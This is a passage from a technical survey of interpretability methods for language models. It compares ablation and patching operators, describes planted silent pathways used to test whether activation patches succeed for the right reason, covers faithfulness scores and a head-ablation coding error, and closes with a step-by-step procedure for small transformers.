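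They also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, because it trained each direction on one pair of facts. Such a direction may only insert the donor's answer, and there is no reason to expect it to work for other facts.

In the toy network, checking whether a patched state is natural doesn't distinguish the correct patch to unit 3 from the patch along the mixed direction. Every natural state has the form (x, 0, x), but the correct patch gives (1, 0, −1). The other patch also creates an unnatural state, and both give the expected output. The patches differ in that unit 3 normally carries x to the output and the mixed direction does not.

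### Hidden pathways with a known answer

Nobody has a complete list of the pathways that GPT-2 small uses, so it is hard to tell how often patches succeed for the wrong reason. To address this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in pretrained models, including GPT-2 small. Each pathway starts from a ReLU unit whose threshold is just above the largest input it receives on any prompt in the experiment, so the unit outputs zero on all those prompts. After a patch, switching these units off shows how much of the answer came through them.

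The two tasks were choosing between "he" and "she", and choosing between "is" and "are". Liu and Chen used DAS to train directions on the models with planted pathways. Of the patches that gave the intended answer in GPT-2 small, the share in which a planted pathway supplied more than half the margin was:

| Kind of pathway | "He" or "she" | "Is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|
| New silent units | 90.2% | 1.0% |
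| Extra input to one existing neuron | 90.0% | 0.2% |
| Extra input to 64 existing neurons | 95.1% | 7.1% |
| Extra input to 128 neurons, each kept within its natural range | 16.5% | 6.7% |

Optimisation can select a hidden pathway over the model's own mechanism, as Makelov and colleagues feared, but the result depends heavily on the task. Liu and Chen attribute the low shares on the second task to a strong natural signal. Their pathways are artificial, so the shares measure what a search does when such pathways exist, not how often training creates them.

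In GPT-2 small on the pronoun task, greater distance from natural activations did not reveal false successes, meaning patches that succeeded only because of a planted pathway. These patches tended to lie closer to their nearest natural neighbour than genuine successes did, plausibly because such a pathway lets a small edit change the answer. A false success lay farther away than a genuine one 35% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

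Checks based only on how far a patched activation lies from natural ones can mislead. *reward-lens* flags distant activations, then labels them harmless if their effect is small and pernicious if it is large. But a patch can pass this check and still work through a hidden pathway, and a distant activation can have a large effect through the normal mechanism.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a stronger design in the language model Gemma 3. The patched activations had cosine similarities above 0.99 with the clean ones, and their lengths differed by no more than about 10%. More usefully, edits at a neighbouring position caused a similar amount of divergence but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, which makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. The comparison does not rule out a specific hidden pathway at the position that mattered. The similarity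 figure is also slightly weaker evidence than it seems, since 95% of natural pairs had a similarity of at least 0.997.

Liu and Chen's test confines each MLP neuron after the patch to the range it covers on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the margin disappears. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, this ranked a false success above a genuine one 83% to 87% of the time for the first three kinds of pathway, but only 54% of the time for the fourth. In the fourth kind, every neuron has a natural value and only the combination is new. A bit-flip patch can go wrong in the same way.

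In unmodified GPT-2 small, the test detected no reliance on out-of-range neurons in any successful patch that replaced the whole residual-stream vector at one position. It detected such reliance in at most 0.8% of successful DAS patches. These results are good evidence against hidden pathways that rely on out-of-range neurons, because the same threshold caught 80% to 90% of the false successes from the three visible kinds of planted pathway. The threshold caught at most 1.5% of the false successes from the in-range kind, so the results don't rule out in-range pathways. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, and it can overestimate reliance on them if other components self-repair.

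### Why an unnatural state can be useful

Experiments often separate causes by breaking a correlation that always holds in natural data. In the earlier example of two heads that always carry the same bit s, without the extra neuron, the score might be 2a₁, in which case head 2 does nothing, or it might be a₁ + a₂. Both formulas give 2s on every input, so ordinary data can't distinguish them. Flipping head 2 alone when s is +1 leaves the score at 2 under the first formula and lowers it to 0 under the second. This experiment works because the flip creates the state (1, −1), which is unnatural under both formulas.

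Patching would reveal much less if it always had to leave the model in a fully natural state. If the state after a patch matches the model's state on another input at every position, the later layers must produce that input's output. The patch can still show where the model holds a piece of information, but we could have learned the output by running the other input.

Grant and colleagues accept part of this defence. They point out that to test whether the model ignores a direction, a researcher may have to move the activation along it, beyond its natural range. They also give an example in which the two views of an unnatural state conflict. A network computes

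y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and h₁ always equals h₂, so on natural inputs only h₃ and h₄ determine the answer. In the state (1, 1, 1, 1), y is 1. Replacing h₂ with 3, its value on another input, gives y = −1 and changes the answer. Grant and colleagues treat this as a harmful case because the effect is not part of the network's normal mechanism. But h₂ does have a causal effect on y, which h₁ cancels on ordinary inputs. The patch correctly reveals a connection in the weights, and the mistake would be to infer that h₂ explains the difference between two natural answers.

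Whether a state is acceptable therefore depends on the claim. Liu and Chen make the same point about control. If the claim is only that changing a subspace is enough to change the model's behaviour, it may not matter that the change works through a pathway that natural inputs don't activate. But a claim about how the model normally solves the task needs evidence that the same pathway operates without the patch.

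Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model usually continues with a larger number. They replaced the input to one head at a time, either with the input it would get if the prompt contained a different number or with the input it would get if noise were added to the number's embedding.

| Heads given a changed input | Probability of a number, with noise | Probability of a number, with another number |
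|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Head 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| Head 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

The two heads may help the model recognise that the preceding token is a number. If so, noise would disrupt that recognition, but swapping in another number would not. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues expect the number swap to keep activations closer to their natural distribution, but acknowledge that without a ground truth they cannot say which method better represents the true mechanism.

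Interventions that stayed closer to natural activations sometimes had a larger effect. When all the heads received the changed input, swapping in another number gave a KL divergence of 3.1 from the original predictions, and noise gave 2.3. The number swap moved probability from one set of numbers to another, while noise often made the model stop predicting numbers.

### Normal and extreme values in a toy network

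A series of experiments on a toy network directly compares values inside and outside the normal range. The experiments test which of two candidate subcircuits, smaller networks that keep only some of the full network's nodes, better explains the full network. Both candidates matched the full network's outputs equally well on noisy inputs and on inputs outside the usual range, so the outputs did not show which explanation was better.

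The experiments then edited individual nodes. If a node is in the subcircuit, making the same edit in the subcircuit and in the full network should change both outputs in the same way. Editing a node outside the subcircuit should leave the full network's output almost unchanged.

| Edited node | Values within the normal range | Values far outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | One candidate follows the full network slightly better | Most candidates pass |
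| Outside the subcircuit | Both candidates pass | All candidates fail |

Extreme values made the test with edits inside the subcircuit too easy and the test with edits outside it too hard. The network uses the tanh function, which levels off for large inputs, so very different edits can push the subcircuit and the full network to the same flat region. That probably explains why most candidates passed the first test. In the second, the extreme values exposed connections that hardly matter in normal operation.

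The winner in the series depends on an average over all four conditions. That average mixes two questions, because an account can describe the network well on ordinary inputs without predicting how the network responds to values it never reaches. The normal-range edits to shared nodes are the most relevant to the ordinary mechanism, and the advantage there was small. The normal range is also defined for each node separately, with no check that the combination of node values occurs on any input, so these edits could still create unnatural states.

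### What running every input can settle

In a model with eight input bits, a researcher can store the internal state for all 256 inputs. Each component has 2,048 possible bit-flip patches, one for each input and bit. The researcher can compare the state after each patch with the stored states to find which patches create a combination that no input produces. The comparison needs a small tolerance because the arithmetic is inexact.

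The number of patches that create a combination of activations no input produces depends on how the components divide the input. Suppose the input has eight bits and two heads provide all the varying information at some layer. If one head depends only on the first four bits and the other only on the last four, each has at most 16 outputs, and every pairing of those outputs occurs on some input. Replacing either head's output with its output from another input therefore never creates a new combination. If instead each head has a different output for each of the 256 inputs, only 256 of the 65,536 possible pairings occur.

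Running all 256 possible inputs also lets a researcher find dormant neurons. The researcher can record each neuron's minimum and maximum over those inputs, then look for patches that push a later neuron outside its range. This would catch the neuron that responds when two normally identical heads differ. If every neuron stays in range, comparing the full list of active and inactive neurons with the lists from the unpatched runs can still reveal a pattern that no input produces, though a new pattern may be harmless.

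The researcher can compare the effects of patches with the effect of changing the bit in the input. Patching all the components that carry the bit at once should reproduce the full effect. If the effects of separate patches don't sum to the full effect, the components interact. In the two-head example, the separate flips had effects of 6 and 2, which sum to 8, while changing the input bit had an effect of 4. Silencing the dormant neuron would reduce the first effect to 2, so the separate effects would sum to 4.

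When several components always change together, no input changes only one of them, so researchers cannot directly observe what a natural change to that one would do, even if they run every possible input. They have to define the component's share of the effect through an experiment, such as silencing a neuron. They can check this definition on every input, but a different definition may give a different share.

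Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that proving a correct hypothesis with path patching would require testing every possible input, which is infeasible for large networks. With a small model, it is feasible to test every input in the model's task. The result applies only to that trained model, those inputs and that output measure, not to longer bit strings or to another model that learned the same task by a different procedure.

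In a language model, a state that is absent from a sample of IOI prompts may still occur in other ordinary text, so the sample can't establish that the state never occurs. Liu and Chen designed their planted units to be inactive on their prompts, but the units may be active on other sentences.

Results can also differ between models. Liu and Chen searched unmodified models for successful patches, excluding the strongest natural directions. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, none of the successful patches relied on out-of-range neurons by their test. In Qwen2.5-7B, on the choice between "is" and "are", 49 of 154 successful patches relied on such neurons when the search excluded only the strongest component and the direction already found by DAS. These 49 are only candidates for hidden pathways, because without planted units Liu and Chen cannot know which mechanism the model normally uses.

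## How much do findings change with the operator, and what checks do they need?

Most published findings about a component come from experiments that used a single operator. When researchers have repeated an experiment with a second operator, the conclusion has sometimes held and sometimes not. A finding can hold under several operators and still be wrong because of a coding error or a missing control.

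### Findings that changed

A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit takes replacement values. *Conditional Co-Ablation* cites Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) for the point that this score can depend on the operator. An extreme example is a circuit in the language model Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. The original test used mean values for the connections outside the circuit, and the score fell to zero when a retest took the values from other prompts.

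An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose the circuit adds 2 to the logit of the correct sport. Everything outside the circuit adds 3 to the sport of the athlete in whichever prompt its activations came from. If the three sports are equally common, its mean adds 1 to each. The logits are then:

| | Correct sport | Donor's sport | Third sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 5 | 0 | 0 |
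| Mean values outside the circuit | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Another prompt's values outside the circuit | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The circuit contributes the same amount in every row. That is enough to make the answer right every time with mean values, which leave the sports otherwise tied, but never with another prompt's values, which add stronger evidence for a different sport.

The retest also included ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact, which destroyed performance under both operators. The results from both operators therefore indicate that the circuit is necessary, and differ only on whether it is sufficient.

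Other choices can change a faithfulness score just as much. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit in GPT-2 small keeps 87% of the full model's margin when the other heads take mean values. That test keeps every connection between the circuit's heads, including connections that the proposed circuit does not contain. Keeping only the proposed connections raised the score to almost 150%. Scores on single prompts varied enormously, with some above 10,000%, presumably because the full model's margin on those prompts was close to zero. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean values. A mean over very few prompts may push the model towards particular wrong names as well as removing information.

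A mismatch between operators can also make a good method look bad. One evaluation of automated circuit searches used tiny transformers whose weights were compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit seemed to be known. The reference circuit consisted of the connections needed to keep full performance under zero-ablation, but the searches used resampling, which replaces activations with those from other inputs. Resampling preserves information that is the same on every input, while zero-ablation removes it. These models need some of that information, so the reference circuit contained connections that the searches could not detect. When a later test used resampling for both the reference circuit and the searches, and made all three search methods replace connections instead of whole components, all three recovered the reference circuit perfectly.

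Operators can disagree about single heads as well. A small experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2.6 billion parameters, looked for the head that drives a feature which responds when a word or phrase repeats. It ablated the heads of one layer in turn and recorded how the feature's activation changed:

| Head | Zero-ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
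| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Zero-ablation suggests that head 3 drives the feature, while mean ablation suggests that no single head in the layer does. Neither conclusion is safe, because both methods have a possible flaw. Head 3's effect under zero-ablation may come from a constant in its output. The means came from the same prompts, all of which contain a repetition, so mean ablation could miss a signal that the head writes at every repetition. Means from similar prompts without a repetition would be a better test. Ablating head 6, however, lowered another feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30% under both operators. The experiment covered only one layer, and the effect sizes come from a single run.

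### Findings that held

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examined circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. It scored model components with EAP-IG and RelP, two methods that estimate patching effects from gradients. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, it selected the top-scoring 10% of components. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the examples. It then ablated each circuit and measured the loss of accuracy on all six tasks.

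Across the 180 combinations of model, circuit and task, the losses under zero- and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97, whichever method had found the circuits. The main conclusion also held. Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were not specific to their tasks, since ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific. The table shows how much more accuracy a task lost from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's, in percentage points:

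| Circuits | Zero-ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Different operators are more likely to give similar results when an experiment removes a large part of the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the 10% of components selected for an example typically included 20 to 24 of the 26 MLP layers. Without those layers, the model is likely to fail whatever values replace them. The neuron circuits were a much smaller fraction of the model, and their accuracy losses agreed somewhat less between operators, with correlations of 0.86 for EAP-IG and 0.80 for RelP.

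*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested four operators on its search for backup heads in GPT-2 small, which compares each head's effect before and after removing the name movers. The figures are the probability that a known backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head:

| Ranking method | Zero | Mean | Resample | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating each head alone | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
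| *Conditional Co-Ablation* | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

The operator changes the result by up to 0.15 when each head is ablated alone, but by only 0.033 when two states are compared. One likely reason is that the method inserts the same replacement in both states, so damage that the replacement does equally in both largely cancels. For the two random operators, the experimenters drew one replacement per head and kept it fixed.

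The agreement is slightly less impressive than it looks, because scores close to 1 have little room to differ. A high score for the whole ranking also does not guarantee that every operator puts the same heads at the top. Zero-ablation ranked only four of the eight known backups among its top eight heads.

### What separates stable findings from unstable ones

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports both outcomes from similar methods. Its experiments replaced the activations of selected groups of 12 MLP neurons at the last token of the prompt.

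The first group of neurons came from Qwen3-0.6B, which answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Zeroing the neurons lowered the margin between the options by 27%. Replacing them with their means over other questions, or with their values on another question, changed it by at most about 1%.

Zero-ablation and mean ablation gave different results because zero-ablation changed the neurons' activations about twenty times as much. A neuron's activation typically had a size of 2.53 but differed from its mean on the other questions by only 0.12. Zero-ablation removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, and Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carry information about any particular question.

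Several common checks would not have revealed this. Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and zeroing the selected group on ten new questions still lowered the margin by 24%. These results show that the effect is real and repeatable, but a constant signal can also produce such an effect.

In the second study, the questions required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. Yavuz again selected 12 neurons for each question by zero-ablation. In Qwen3-1.7B, setting these neurons to zero lowered the margin by a median of 131% of its clean value, and inserting their activations from a different question lowered it by a median of 137%. The confidence intervals are wide, but the results show no sign of the earlier disagreement. Inserting another question's activations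 could have an effect only because they vary between questions.

A researcher can check for this problem before ablating anything by comparing the variation in a component's output to the size of its mean. If the variation is relatively small, zero-ablation mostly measures the effect of removing a constant. The component may still matter, because later layers may respond strongly to small changes.

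Findings also depend on how many components are replaced. Testing whether a circuit is sufficient usually means replacing most of the model, so any misleading signal in the replacements can accumulate. That fits the sports circuit, where the operators gave similar results when the experiment removed the circuit and different ones when it removed everything else.

### Ablating a head in the right place

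Comparing operators cannot reveal that the code applies them in the wrong place. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error while auditing existing code for ablating heads in GPT-2 small.

Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 layer produces 64 numbers. The model joins these into one list of 768 and multiplies it by a single output matrix, so every entry of the result can contain contributions from all 12 heads. Removing one head requires zeroing its 64 numbers before this multiplication, but the faulty code zeroed 64 entries of the result.

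In a reduced version with two heads, let the matrix turn the first head's output into (1, 3) and the second head's output into (4, 2):

| Intervention | Vector added to the residual stream |
|---|---|
| None | (5, 5) |
| Zero head 1 before the multiplication | (4, 2) |
| Zero the first entry after the multiplication | (0, 5) |

The faulty version leaves most of head 1's contribution in place and removes most of head 2's.

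Huang compared the two versions on a copying task. Each prompt has four words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and the model should continue with the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap.

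Overwriting an activation with itself is a common test for coding errors, but it would not catch this one because it changes nothing at either location. Huang's code instead checks that the intervention zeroes only the requested head's numbers, and that removing the intervention restores the original output exactly. A researcher can also calculate a head's contribution separately by multiplying its 64 numbers by its part of the output matrix. Zeroing the head should change the attention layer's output by exactly that amount. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also intervenes before the multiplication by the output matrix.

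### Floors and ceilings

Huang used simple addition as a second task to test whether the heads found for copying matter only for copying. GPT-2 small answered 0% of the addition problems correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, and any set of heads would appear specific to copying by that measure.

Ablating the five heads with the largest effects on copying, one at a time, lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.412 on copying and about 0.27 on addition. These heads therefore affect both tasks.

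The model's accuracy on copying was 99.5%, which causes the opposite problem. The average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, equivalent to a probability of about 0.44. That probability can fall a long way before another word overtakes it, and accuracy would not change until then.

Even with a continuous measure, addition is not a good control task, because GPT-2 small cannot do the sums. A lower log-probability may only mean that the model is less likely to output a number. A task that the model performs well but not perfectly would be more informative. Similarly, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Gemma 2 2B answered 51% of the true-or-false logic problems correctly, which is barely better than guessing, so removing a circuit could hardly lower its accuracy.

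### Held-out data and matched controls

Selecting the largest of many measured effects tends to overstate their size. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect and the measurements were independent random noise, the largest measurement would still be about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average. Huang therefore used 100 copying prompts to select the five heads with the largest effects and another 100 to remeasure those effects.

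The selected heads also need comparison groups. Huang drew 1,000 random groups of five heads, and another 1,000 groups from the same layers as the selected heads but excluding those heads. Matching the layers matters because four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers, where a change can affect almost everything that follows.

| Heads | Average fall in log-probability | Middle 90% of draws |
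|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | – |
| Five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Five other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the 2,000 control groups matched the effect of the five selected heads, but this test is fairly easy to pass. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974), so the top five from one half were almost certain to beat random heads on the other. The result shows that the effect is repeatable, but not what the heads do. The figures are also averages of single-head ablations. Huang did not ablate the five heads together, so the comparison cannot reveal redundancy between them.

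The test of specificity was harder to pass. In GPT-2 small, the selected heads' effect was 0.139 larger on copying than on addition, versus an average of 0.011 for random groups. Almost 8% of the random groups showed a difference at least as large as the selected heads did. In a larger rerun that Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 prompts per task, the selected heads' difference fell to 0.056, and about 27% of random groups matched or exceeded it. Huang concludes that the evidence does not support a role specific to copying in GPT-2 small. In DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492, and no random group reached it.

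Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, report much stronger specificity in models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Zeroing as few as five heads lowered performance on the target task by up to 60% and largely preserved performance on unrelated tasks. Where possible, they also tested the same ability on a second dataset, which guards against heads that matter only for the format of one benchmark. Removing some other heads damaged many tasks at once, and a researcher who tested only one task could easily mistake such a head for one specific to that task.

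Bair and colleagues looked only for attention heads, while the unspecific circuits in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* consist largely of MLP layers, so the two results may be compatible even though they seem to conflict. Because Bair and colleagues used zero-ablation, it also remains open whether the heads they found carry information about the particular problem. A head that writes the same vector on every mathematics problem, and on no other kind of text, would pass all their tests without carrying any.

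A matched control is not always possible. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares each circuit with a random set of outside components meant to match it in size and in its mix of heads and MLP layers. For addition in Llama-3.2-3B, the 10% of components that EAP-IG selected included all 28 of the model's MLP layers, leaving none for the control. In cases like this, part of the difference between circuit and control may come from removing MLP layers rather than heads.

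### Changing the donor

When a patch inserts an activation from another input (the donor), one control is to patch random components instead. Another is to patch the same components using an unrelated donor, which tests whether the donor's content matters.

Yavuz gave models two-step questions and replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their activations from the first step alone. In one question, the first step asks for the main character of *The Lion King*. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the patched model ranked the first step's answer (here, Simba) above the final answer (Scar). Patching 12 random neurons in the same way never had this effect.

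When the donor was an unrelated two-step question, the patch still lowered the margin by a median of 85% to 92%, depending on the model, so much of the drop did not require information about Simba. Yavuz therefore attributes part of the effect to disruption and does not claim that the neurons encode only the first step's answer.

Patching from the first step raised the logit of that step's answer by a median of 4.1 and lowered the logit of the final answer by 3.7. Zeroing a group that Yavuz had selected by zero-ablation raised the first logit less, by 2.7, and lowered the second more, by 5.4. The most useful comparison would be how far the unrelated donor raises the logit for Simba.

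Yavuz also patched all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching the full group changed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. A successful patch to a group therefore does not show that the whole group is necessary, or that no other group would work.

### A procedure for a small transformer

The operator should follow from the claim. For a model trained on binary inputs, the main choices are:

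| Claim to test | Operator | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The model depends on this output, including any constant in it | Zero-ablation | Mean ablation, which leaves the constant in place |
| The component helps by responding to the input | Mean ablation over all inputs | Resampling, in case the component never outputs its mean |
| The component carries bit 3 | Bit-flip patch of bit 3 | Patches that flip each of the other bits |
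| The model could manage without what the component conveys | Optimal constant | Mean ablation |
| The component can impose another input's answer | Patch from that input | Patch from a different input with the receiver's own answer |

A sign-flip rarely needs a place in this list, because with a linear readout it only doubles the effect of zero-ablation.

An experiment on a model with eight input bits could then proceed as follows.

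1. **Write down the claim and the result that would count against it.** Choose the operator, the reference set and the output measure before looking at any effects.
2. **Test the code.** Overwrite an activation with itself and check that nothing changes. Then zero one head and check that the attention layer's output changes by exactly the head's separately calculated contribution.
3. **Run all 256 inputs.** Store the margins and activations, and calculate how much each component's output varies compared with the size of its mean. Mark any input on which the clean margin is close to zero, since normalised effects are unreliable there.
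4. **Apply the chosen operator and its comparison to every component.** If they disagree, check whether the component has a large constant output or whether the replacement is a value that it never produces. Averaging the two results would only hide the reason for the disagreement.
5. **Patch in both directions and ablate components together.** This can reveal redundant components and components that work only in combination.
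6. **Trace the route of the effect.** Removing an early head can change both where later heads attend and what they copy. Repeat the ablation with the later heads' attention weights held at their clean values. If the effect disappears, it depended on a change in attention. Check too whether the patch activates neurons that stay silent on all 256 inputs.
7. **Use controls that suit the size of the model.** With four heads, report all four instead of comparing one with a random sample. With hundreds of neurons, compare the selected group with groups of the same size from the same layer. To claim that a component is specific to one task, measure its effect on another task that the model can perform.
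8. **Train the model again with other random seeds.** With every input included, the effects have no sampling error, so held-out prompts are unnecessary unless the claim extends to other inputs. But Li, Guo and Andreas found that models can learn different procedures when only the order of the training data differs. Select the components in one trained model by a stated rule, and apply the same rule in the others.
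9. **Report signed effects separately for each correct answer.** State which margin is subtracted from which, and give the changes in both logits. An average over the answers can hide a change of sign, as it did for head B under zero-ablation in the earlier four-head example.
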